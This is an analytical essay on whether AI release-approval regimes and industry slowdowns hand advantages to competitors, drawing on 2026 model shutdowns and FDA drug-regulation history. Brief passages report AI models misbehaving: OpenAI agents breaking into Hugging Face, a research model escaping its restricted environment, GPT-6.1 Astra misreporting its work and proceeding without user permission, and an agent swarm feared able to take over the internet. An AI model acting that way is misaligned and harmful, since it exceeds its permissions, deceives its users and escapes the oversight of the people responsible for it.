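Z.ai had the best opportunity. It launched GLM-5.2 one day after the shutdown, and its founder called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" while pointing out that his own model was fully open. Z.ai's shares rallied, and one analyst quoted in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) took this as a sign that investors saw the opportunity immediately. Z.ai must have developed the model before the shutdown, so the shutdown gave it publicity for a launch that was coming anyway.

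American businesses did not rush to switch suppliers. Ramp doesn't directly measure the use of Chinese models, so it uses the share of AI-buying businesses that pay for platforms offering many models, including open and Chinese ones. That share was 4.5% in January, 5.8% in June and 6.1% in July. Among the businesses using these platforms in June, 93.2% also used Anthropic. They seem to have been adding a cheaper supplier for some tasks, and the share began rising months before the order.

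Less is known about foreign customers. The order targeted foreign access, and Fortune (2026) warned in mid-June that customers abroad might shift toward suppliers in their own countries. Ramp's data covers only American companies, so it excludes the customers with the most reason to leave. Any shift could also take time to appear. For example, a German bank that decided in June never to depend on a model the US government can switch off might not change its contracts until the following year.

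Investors' fears mostly faded. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares forecasts of Anthropic's stock market listing made before the order, during the shutdown and after it. The central estimates barely moved, but during the shutdown the estimated chance of a listing by May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%, and the low-end valuation fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. When the government withdrew the controls, the low-end valuation regained about three-quarters of that loss, rising to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than forecast during the shutdown.

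Anthropic's prospectus still lists the episode as a risk and warns that similar orders could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The prospectus also warns of material revenue losses, but from an earlier dispute, in which Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

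### OpenAI's delays

While Fable was still off, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. The company began with about 20 partners, and Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", as Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI released the model to the public about two weeks later, on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). A White House official denied that the government had given any approval, since OpenAI did not need it (Axios' *Scoop* (2026) carries both accounts).

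The launch succeeded despite the wait. Willison quotes a press report from later that quarter that said OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $40 billion, up 35% so far that quarter, and credited GPT-5.6 with reviving the company after a slow start to the year.

OpenAI imposed the later delays on itself. On 18 August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold, though work on products continued. It had also stopped using its most advanced models for research tasks that could run code or reach the internet. It later allowed these tasks under tighter restrictions, approving them one by one. Meeting the new security standards caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training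 run on hold over cyber risks*.

A month later a research model escaped its restricted environment, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. On 28 September, during the pause, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had done and more inclined to continue without the user's permission. OpenAI told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

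The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived in mid-November. OpenAI's next flagship therefore reached customers two to seven weeks late, depending on when in October the company would have launched GPT-6.1. On 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

| What was held back | Who decided | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Commerce Department | 18 days |
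| Public release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | About 2 weeks |
| Some of OpenAI's training | OpenAI | 2 weeks |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Never released; successor 2–7 weeks later |

OpenAI's two research pauses add up to about 25 days, slightly more than the 23 days that approval by all five keyholders took in the earlier example. A company can evidently lose that much time in one season and remain among the leading developers. But the pauses did not stop all of OpenAI's research, and a rule that delayed every new model by 23 days would add up to far more than 25 days over a few years.

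### Why these cases settle less than they seem to

Nobody can observe where the two companies would have been without the delays. OpenAI might have ranked first in November instead of second, and it says in its November statement on managing risk that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. No similar developer went through the same months undisturbed, and comparing OpenAI with Anthropic doesn't help much, because the government held both back in June.

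Chinese developers come closest to a comparison group that the delays did not affect, and they did gain some ground. Moonshot's lag at release, described earlier, shrank by 31 days between its summer model and its November model. A one-month delay for American developers would explain roughly that change, but so would faster progress at Moonshot that autumn.

In each case, one government or one company made the final decision. Fable came back once Lutnick was satisfied. If Anthropic had needed approval from four more people with different concerns, it might have had to train a different fix for each of them. OpenAI could end its own pauses as soon as it judged the risk acceptable and keep its product teams working in the meantime, but a developer waiting for independent keyholders can do neither.

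The delays were also short, and the companies affected could afford them. Anthropic kept selling its other models throughout June, and OpenAI already had a flagship model on sale when it shelved the next one. A small developer with a single model would have had nothing to sell for 18 days.

The cases count against the strongest version of the outpacing argument, that a leading developer that stops for a few weeks falls permanently behind. They provide much less evidence about delays of several months, or about short delays that recur with every release.

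### The drug law of 1962

Economists have better comparisons for medicines, because countries tightened their rules at different times and thousands of products have gone through them.

From 1938 to 1962, American law allowed a company to sell a new drug 60 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration unless the agency intervened. In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer there, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each time the 60 days started again. By the end of 1961, doctors in Europe and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States.

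Congress responded with the Kefauver–Harris Amendments of October 1962. A company now had to prove that its drug was both safe and effective, and could not sell the drug until the FDA explicitly approved it.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman counted about 40 new drugs a year before the amendments and about 16 a year after them. He used the earlier years to estimate how many drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments as the market grew, and concluded that the amendments accounted for essentially the whole fall. He also looked for a benefit from keeping useless drugs off the market. If many had been sold under the old system, their sales should have dropped as doctors tried them and gave up on them, but he found little sign of this. Overall, he estimated that the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their drug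 purchases.

His critics attacked both halves of the calculation. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), in a comment on the paper, questioned whether sales are a good guide to how well a drug works. Patients often recover anyway, and a doctor may credit the drug. The FDA's review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 gives this objection considerable support. By 1984 the agency had reviewed 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, about 30%, ineffective. Some of the drugs that never reached the market after 1962 would presumably have been ineffective too.

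The other difficulty is that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before the law passed, perhaps because researchers had used up the easier discoveries. Peltzman did not have a country without the amendments for comparison. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compares the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened in the United States without the amendments, the amendments account for the remaining factor of two. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas estimated that the amendments multiplied the cost of a new drug by about 2.3.

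That effect is smaller than the one Peltzman found, but still large. It includes the cost of running bigger trials as well as the time spent waiting for a decision. Britain is also an imperfect comparison, since it introduced its own safety reviews in 1964.

### The lag behind Europe

American patients also got new drugs later than British patients. In *Introduction of New Therapeutic Drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared the two countries over the decade from 1962. Among drugs that reached both markets, about twice as many appeared first in Britain as in the United States. Nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. The difference became known as the drug lag.

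Slow drug approval harms patients whom a drug would have helped and protects those it would have hurt. When reviewers approve a dangerous drug such as thalidomide, the harm is widely reported, but patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know which drug would have helped them. This gives reviewers a reason to be slower than the public interest requires. Parties who must approve an AI model would have a similar incentive, because people can see the damage an approved model does but not the uses a refused one would have had.

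### Faster reviews after 1992

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. The agency used the money to hire about 600 more staff. In return, it agreed that by 1997 it would act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority ones within six.

The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Hiring more reviewers seems to have mattered more than where the money came from. Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues found in *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003) that reviews sped up as the number of reviewers grew, whoever paid for them.

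The FDA could meet its target by refusing an application as well as by approving it. If it missed the target, the application stayed open, so silence counted as neither approval nor refusal, the two options discussed earlier. The pressure on the agency came from Congress, which has to renew the fees every five years. AI keyholders could have a similar arrangement if someone could cut their funding for being late but could not dictate their decisions.

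The auditors found that safety problems led companies to withdraw 3.1% of the drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000, when approval was faster. The difference is small given how few drugs are withdrawn. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that no more than 56,000 years were lost to drugs later withdrawn.

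Review deadlines may have slightly reduced drug safety. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and the study relies on a small number of withdrawals. But the reported pattern is what one would expect if reviewers rush their hardest cases to meet a deadline.

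The US lag behind Europe eventually disappeared. For drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, Downing and colleagues found a median total review time of 322 days at the FDA and 366 at the European Medicines Agency (*Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics*, 2012). The United States closed this gap while still requiring proof that a drug works. Much of the earlier delay therefore came from how the FDA worked rather than from the need for its approval.

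### Why a drug delay seldom helps a rival

The FDA's rules bind every company that wants to sell drugs in the United States. During the drug lag, British and American companies both had to wait for American approval, and American companies could sell in Britain in the meantime. The delay harmed patients, but it didn't let unregulated sellers into the American market. The drug record is therefore good evidence about how approval harms the public, but weak evidence about whether a developer bound by a rule loses to one that isn't.

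Patents add to the difference between drug companies and AI developers. A company whose drug is delayed at the FDA usually has a patent that stops anyone else from selling the same molecule. Since 1984, American law has also let companies recover up to five years of patent life lost to testing and review. An AI developer has no such protection, so if approval takes three months, a rival can train a model with the same abilities without owing the developer anything.

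National borders also restrict medicines more than software. An American hospital in 1970 could not simply order a drug that only Britain had approved, but an American company today can download a Chinese model's weights in an afternoon. An AI model can also help build its successor, whereas a drug awaiting approval does not help chemists discover the next one. A rule that kept developers from using new models in-house would therefore deprive them of that help, a loss that drug companies never faced.

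Even so, the drug rules did affect which of the regulated companies came out ahead. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the 1962 amendments badly damaged the research productivity of smaller American drug companies. The largest companies suffered much less, and their sales grew because fewer competitors were bringing out new drugs.

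## Could a keyholder or a leading company use delay against a competitor?

A keyholder or leading company could use delay against a competitor, sometimes while losing almost nothing itself. A keyholder that sells a competing model keeps customers while a rival's release is delayed. One that owns shares in a competing developer gains as those shares rise, and one that answers to a rival government may want the delay even if it makes no money from it. The best evidence comes from American drug regulation, where makers of brand-name drugs often objected to cheaper copies shortly before the government approved them, and the government rejected most of the objections.

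Suppose a new model would take $5 million a day in sales from one of five keyholders. All five have to answer within 30 days, and if they work honestly the average wait is about 20 days. If the competing keyholder waits until the last day to answer, the wait becomes 30 days. The extra ten days save it about $50 million in sales, and an outsider can't easily tell a stalled review from a thorough one.

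### Raising a rival's costs

The textbook way to hurt a competitor is to sell below cost until it gives up, which loses money from the first day and pays off only if the competitor leaves. Salop and Scheffman (1983) pointed out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a firm can instead make its rivals' business more expensive. The firm then profits immediately, even if its rivals stay, because it earns more against high-cost competitors than against low-cost ones.

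For example, suppose a large AI company competes with several small ones that spend $10 a month on each customer, which keeps the market price at $10. A new testing rule adds $2 per customer to the small companies' costs but only 50 cents to the large one's, because it spreads the testing over far more customers. If the price rises to $12, the large company earns $1.50 more per customer. If customers are quick to cancel and the price rises by only 30 cents, it earns 20 cents less per customer. In Salop and Scheffman's model, raising rivals' costs is profitable when the price the large company can charge for the same output rises by more than its average cost.

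They list government regulation among the possible tools, and note that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the firm behind it virtually nothing. A leading AI company could therefore gain by lobbying for an approval rule that it already meets, even if it holds no key.

### Amazon's report on Fable 5

The June 2026 order against Anthropic followed a report from Amazon, which has interests on several sides. It sells AI services through its cloud business and had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. It has also announced a $50 billion investment in Anthropic's rival OpenAI.

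*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a pre-scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. The order came the next evening. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives Amazon a more active role, reporting that it called officials to share its report and that at least five other companies called too.

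None of these accounts shows that Amazon meant to hurt Anthropic, and Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls. Amazon also had a lot to lose if Anthropic suffered. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $53.4 billion of non-operating income in the second quarter, mainly from its Anthropic investments. Amazon's report was also not the only cause of the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

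Amazon had no formal vote, yet its report helped take a competitor's product off the market within about a day. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Rasser says that when "private, unvalidated corporate claims dictate public outcomes", the system is already captured, and wants Congress to create a review agency with safeguards against capture and the power to order proportionate emergency remedies.

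Competitors should be allowed to submit evidence of faults, since few others have the skill to find them. But someone without a stake in the outcome should have to reproduce that evidence before the keyholders vote.

### Petitions against cheaper drugs

Anyone can file a citizen petition asking the FDA to take an action or refrain from one. The process dates from the 1970s and was meant for ordinary people with concerns about food or medicines, but brand-name drug companies have also used it against competitors. When a competitor applies to sell a generic, a cheaper equivalent of an existing drug, the brand-name company can petition the FDA to require more tests. If the FDA delays approval while it considers the petition, the brand-name company can keep charging full price.

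In *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games*, Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues (2017) examined every petition to the FDA from 2000 to 2012 and found 249 that could have delayed a generic drug. These were nearly 15% of the total, which included petitions about food and tobacco. Generic applications took about four years on average, but these petitions were most often filed in the last six months before approval. The paper cites studies in which the FDA denied 81% of competitors' petitions between 2001 and 2010 and, between 2011 and 2015, 92% of the type most often used against generics.

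Feldman (2020), in *The Burden on Society from Eleventh-Hour "Citizen Petitions"*, estimated the cost from cases where a petition was probably the last obstacle to a generic drug. In these cases, the FDA's denial of the petition and its approval of the generic came no more than one business day apart, and sales began within a week. Four petitions met these conditions and had good enough sales data. Together they delayed generics by 521 days and cost the public $1.9 billion, or about $3.6 million a day.

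Feldman calls this estimate conservative because it leaves out petitions that were only one of several obstacles. But the FDA may wait to answer a petition until the generic is ready for approval, in which case the two decisions would coincide even if the petition had delayed nothing. The agency's own count is much lower. Between fiscal years 2008 and 2015, the FDA found that nine petitions had delayed ten approvals. It reported no delays for fiscal 2012, although two of Feldman's four cases fall in that year, including the most expensive one, which involved a depression drug. The FDA has a reason to report few delays, since the law forbids it to delay a generic over a petition unless public health requires it. The true cost is probably somewhere between the two accounts.

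The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, described an extreme case in its 2017 *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* against the drug company ViroPharma. ViroPharma sold Vancocin, an antibiotic for a dangerous gut infection, which no longer had patent protection. According to the FTC, the company made 43 submissions to the FDA and filed three lawsuits between 2006 and 2012, without the clinical data that its own consultant had said was necessary. Sixteen independent experts unanimously rejected its argument in 2009, but it kept filing. The FDA approved three generics in April 2012, on the same day it dismissed the petitions. The FTC put the cost to patients and other buyers at hundreds of millions of dollars.

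No court ruled on whether ViroPharma had abused the process. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in 2019 because the FTC had sued years after the filings stopped and had not shown that the company was about to break the law.

These companies could only object from outside. A competitor with a key could cause delay without making an argument, just by acting slowly. Delay would also matter more in AI. Feldman's four cases average 130 days, longer than the three months by which the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one in December.

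### What reviewers learn

A keyholder may need to see a developer's training methods, unreleased test results and launch plans. For example, Amodei has proposed giving evaluators inside AI companies "ongoing, employee-like access" that covers both the finished models and how the companies train them.

A leak can do more damage than a delay because the developer can't take the secret back. The risk grows with the number of people who know it. If five keyholders each assign ten reviewers, and each reviewer has a 1% chance of leaking something important in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. With a single team of ten, it is about 10%.

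The usual protections are confidentiality agreements, secure rooms where reviewers can read documents but not copy them, and a waiting period before a reviewer may work for a competitor. Companies planning a merger often use a "clean team", a small group that sees both sides' sensitive data and passes on only its conclusions. AI keyholders could similarly have one team examine the model and report only its findings to all of them.

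Staff who change jobs are harder to control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf expects that evaluators who have the same skills and work in the same office for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf worries that they will go easy on a future employer, but an evaluator who joins a rival instead takes the developer's secrets along. A paid waiting period between jobs would reduce both problems, though it would make evaluators more expensive.

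None of this hides the timing of a launch. A competitor that receives a request for approval knows that a new model is coming and can bring forward its own release or cut its prices. This is a good reason to keep competitors off the panel altogether.

Confidentiality agreements are of little use against a keyholder who answers to a rival government, because the developer could hardly enforce one in that government's country. The keyholder could instead run agreed tests through a restricted connection, seeing the model's answers but not its weights or training methods. That would protect most of the developer's secrets, but the keyholder could still delay approval.

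### When the leader asks everyone to slow down

A company that isn't a keyholder can also use delay by asking the government to impose it on everyone. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Herrera and Nolan.

Karpf makes a more careful version of this charge in response to Amodei's September essay, which called for outside evaluators at every leading developer, common rules for AI companies in democratic countries and coordination with China. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine and calls the proposals potentially good ideas. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked for a slower one, and that Anthropic already does the testing and auditing Amodei wants the government to require. He thinks the proposals "all benefit Anthropic" and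 that the company can revise them if they get in its way. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

Whether the leader gives up the most by slowing down, as the usual reply claims, depends on what the rule requires. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter, while a startup might earn $100 million a year. A rule requiring $20 million of testing a year would cost Anthropic about 0.03% of its annualized revenue and the startup 20%. If the rule instead required a 30-day wait before each model release, Anthropic would lose far more money, but the two companies might lose a similar share of their sales. Karpf's charge is therefore stronger against expensive testing requirements than against waiting periods. The drug law of 1962 fits this pattern, since it hurt small companies' research much more than large companies'.

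Anthropic would also keep its competitive position if everyone slowed down equally, so it clearly gives something up only when it slows down alone, as it has since done with its 14-day wait.

Altman and Musk also backed a slowdown even though their companies were behind, which is hard to explain if a slowdown helps only the leader. It might still help all three companies against newcomers.

Even if the charge is right about Anthropic's interests, it doesn't show that slowing down is a bad idea. It is a better argument against letting Anthropic write the rules. Karpf himself wants the government to enforce oversight, because he expects the industry to capture any monitor without legal authority.

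### Limiting the abuse

The most obvious remedy is to exclude anyone who sells a competing model or owns a significant stake in the applicant or its rivals. This is hard because the large technology companies that know most about AI have invested in one another. A keyholder who steps aside also needs a substitute. If three of five keyholders must approve and one steps aside without a substitute, approval still requires three of the remaining four, so stepping aside has the same effect as refusing.

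Written reasons make it harder for a keyholder to refuse on a pretext. They also show the developer what to fix, which Anthropic says the June letter did not do. An auditor can check them for bias, although the evidence would build up slowly. In the earlier example, where reviews average ten days, an honest keyholder takes more than 25 days about 8% of the time, so one slow review of a rival's model is weak evidence of bias. Two in a row would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, but by then the rival has lost weeks on two releases.

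In 2007, Congress tried to limit the use of petitions to delay generic drugs. It gave the FDA 180 days to answer a petition, later cut to 150, and required petitioners to certify that they had not delayed filing on purpose. If the FDA holds up a generic, it must give the applicant a summary of the reasons within 30 days. Late petitions continued. Feldman, Gray and Ashkenazi, in *Empirical Evidence of Drug Companies Using Citizen Petitions to Hold Off Competition*, found that the share of petitions filed within 18 months of the generic's approval rose from 41% before the reform to 56% after it. The deadline itself may explain some of the increase. Before 2007 a petition could hold up a generic for longer, so even a last-minute petition could come more than 18 months before approval.

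Filings eventually fell from 11 in fiscal 2019 to four in fiscal 2023, when no petition delayed an approval, according to the FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*. In September 2019 the agency had announced that it would tell the FTC and Congress about petitions filed mainly to cause delay. The FDA thinks its new guidance may have contributed to the fall, but the guidance also set out which petitions count, so part of the fall may come from how petitions were counted. The deadline also forces the FDA to answer these petitions before others that raise more important safety concerns.

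The FDA's record also suggests that competitors' objections should not be ignored. Of the 265 petitions it resolved under the 2007 law, it granted 10 in full and 58 in part, so about a quarter had at least some merit.

An appeal helps only if it is quick. A developer that releases a new model every four months gains little from winning a case after six months. Keyholders could agree on a standing panel that rules within a week and can overturn a refusal unsupported by evidence. The panel should be more reluctant to overturn a refusal based on a failed test, because a developer with good lawyers could otherwise use appeals to wear down an honest keyholder.

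A quorum that no single competitor can block is probably the best protection, because it works without anyone having to prove why a keyholder delayed. If any three of five keyholders can approve a release, one who never answers raises the average wait from about 8 days to 11. Two who never answer raise it to 18, and three can block the release. The rule also has to account for who influences the keyholders, because an investor with influence over three of the five could stop any rival's model, even if each of the three looked formally independent.

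## Would the disadvantage disappear if the rule applied to everyone?

Most of the disadvantage would disappear among developers who obey the rule. If two companies are six months apart and both wait two months for approval, they are still six months apart. The Pacing the Frontier petition of July 2026 relies on this reasoning. But some shared rules shrink a lead even when everyone complies, and no government has yet found a way to bind everyone.

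### Waits, slowdowns and ceilings

A common rule can make every developer wait the same amount of time, slow everyone by the same proportion, or bar everyone from passing a certain level of capability. Each would affect a six-month lead differently.

| Common rule | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|
| A single two-month wait for each developer | 6 months |
| Everyone works at 80% of their former speed | 7.5 months |
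| A ceiling at the leader's present level for 4 months | 2 months |
| The same ceiling for 6 months or longer | None |

A lead is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, so slowing the follower to 80% of its speed stretches a six-month lead to 7.5 months (6/0.8). A ceiling shrinks the lead by a month for every month the leader waits at it, because the follower keeps improving underneath. The leader may regain some of its lead later, because it can spend the wait developing better training methods that it isn't yet allowed to use.

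The same approval wait can also slow some developers more than others. Suppose two developers work at the same underlying speed, but the leader produces a new model every two months and the follower every four, and each must wait a month for approval before starting the next one. The leader keeps 67% of its speed and the follower 80%, so the follower closes a six-month lead in just under four years.

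The same rule can also produce different waits. In the earlier example, where five keyholders review in parallel and all must approve, the wait averages 23 days but varies a lot. If the leader applies ten days before a rival, the rival still gets approved first about 25% of the time. With a 30-day head start, that falls to 4%. Long leads would therefore usually hold, but chance would partly decide the order of launches that are close together.

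Queues are another problem, since a universal rule gives the keyholders more work. Suppose a keyholder has one team, which takes ten days on average over each review, and every developer submits a model every four months. If requests arrive at random, the average time from submission to decision is

1/(r − a),

where r is the number of reviews the team can finish per day and a is the number of requests per day. With one developer this comes to 11 days, and with ten developers to 60. A second team would bring it back down to about 12. The queue treats the ten developers alike, but it gives anyone outside the rule 60 days to catch up instead of 11.

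Testing costs burden small companies more, as the earlier comparison between Anthropic and a startup showed, so lawmakers usually exempt them. The draft AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would exempt developers whose systems took less than $100 million of computing. Thresholds like this go out of date quickly. If training efficiency keeps improving about sixfold a year, a model that takes $100 million of computing today will take about $17 million a year from now, and its developer will be exempt.

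Applying the rule to everyone also doesn't help people who use a faulty model. If every developer must wait 23 days to install a patch, none of them loses customers to a faster rival, but customers can't switch to a supplier that has already fixed the fault.

### What a cheat would gain

The more developers obey a rule, the more one of them can gain by breaking it. Suppose five equal developers each finish at an average rate of one a year, as in the patent-race calculation. If all or none of them wait, each has a 20% chance of finishing first. The table shows one developer's chance when it does the opposite of the other four.

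| Length of the wait | It waits and the others don't | It skips the wait and the others obey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 14% | 26% |
| 3 months | 7% | 38% |
| 6 months | 3% | 51% |

A competitor that skips the wait races alone while the others hold back. If the wait is three months, it has a 22% chance of finishing in that time, and if it doesn't, it still has a 20% chance of winning afterward, for a total of 38% (22% + 78% × 20%). Skipping the wait therefore raises its chance of winning by 18 percentage points when everyone else obeys the rule, compared with 13 points when nobody else does.

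If the winner took a prize of $100 billion, those 18 points would be worth about $18 billion. The European Union's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would cost a company with Anthropic's third-quarter sales about $2 billion, and three months of the Kill Switch Act's largest daily fine would come to $1.8 billion. A developer could pay either fine and still be far ahead. With a prize of $10 billion, the fines would roughly match the gain, provided that regulators caught every developer that cheated. An order to take the model off the market is a much stronger threat, because a developer that cheated would then lose the prize itself.

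### From one company to the whole world

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps, each covering more developers than the last. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He doesn't insist on that order. Developers would keep training models throughout but take enough time to make them safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

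| Who must obey | Who escapes |
|---|---|
| All developers in one country | Foreign developers, and local ones below the size threshold |
| All who sell into one market | Developers with no sales there |
| All developers in a group of allied states | Developers in China and other outside countries |
| All developers in the world | Secret projects |

However widely the rule applies, people who have already downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it. The rule can stop developers from publishing new models, but only where it applies. If American law stopped Amazon from publishing its model weights, an American company could download weights from Moonshot, a Chinese developer, instead.

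The time needed to set up each level also matters. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. Governments would almost certainly need longer than that to negotiate a worldwide treaty, which is a good reason to begin with the narrower levels.

#### One country

The broadest commitment among American developers is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

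- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements, and none of the four layers lets an outsider hold back a model. The accord therefore adds scrutiny without putting anyone at much of a disadvantage, and it wouldn't stop a signatory from racing. Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, is not among the six companies.

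The signatories disagree about what comes next. The text leaves room for later laws, and Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, by contrast, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The timing was awkward for self-policing because, as Basu notes, the New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

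Amodei has wanted a law since at least June, when he called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In his November essay, he outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI), and pacing of the frontier. As described earlier, the speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in its research. Because everyone would wait equally long, it would mostly preserve the order among American companies.

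The main dispute over such a law is whether it should override state laws. Amodei wants it to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, though he would let Congress override the states on ordinary matters such as deepfakes and content labels. Extra state rules could increase the number of required approvals. If five states each required their own approval on top of a federal one, and all six reviews took ten days on average and ran in parallel, a developer selling nationwide would wait about 25 days for the slowest, instead of ten for the federal review alone.

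Of the bills already in Congress, the Kill Switch Act would treat large developers alike, but it covers only halts after an incident. Amodei backs three others in response to worries about China. Those bills, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, concern chips and would not make American developers wait.

#### One market

A rule like the European Union's applies to every company that sells there, but it delays only sales in that market. A developer can launch at home first, as drug companies did when American approval was slow, and competition elsewhere continues as before.

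Europe could instead ban any model that its developer had used in-house without first waiting the required time. Each developer would then compare its European revenue with the revenue it would lose by waiting. A developer that earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe and would lose a tenth by waiting would comply, but one that earned only 2% there would leave. The one that left would probably be one of the Chinese companies that it is most important for the rule to cover.

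#### Allied states

Allies could save time by accepting each other's approvals, so that a model approved in Britain could also be sold in Canada and Japan. But developers will look for the easiest reviewer. If each of five countries independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly approving a dangerous model, a developer that can apply to all five and needs only one approval has a 41% chance of getting it approved (1 − 0.9⁵). Allies could prevent this by also accepting each other's refusals, unless the developer had repaired the model.

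Companies can't easily build such a system themselves. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally challenging and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, even when they have a good reason.

Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as great as Amodei thinks, oversight cannot be limited to one coalition. It calls for a United Nations process on verification and for a body, with wider legitimacy than any coalition, that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. That would prevent developers from avoiding the rule through non-member countries, but it might also require rival governments to approve decisions by each other's companies, which would give those governments opportunities to delay them deliberately.

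#### The whole world

The most ambitious proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans dangerous research until development can continue safely. People could keep using today's safe applications. These limits would let others gradually catch up with the leader, but nobody could overtake it without breaking the agreement.

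The US and China have so far agreed only to talk. In late September they set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

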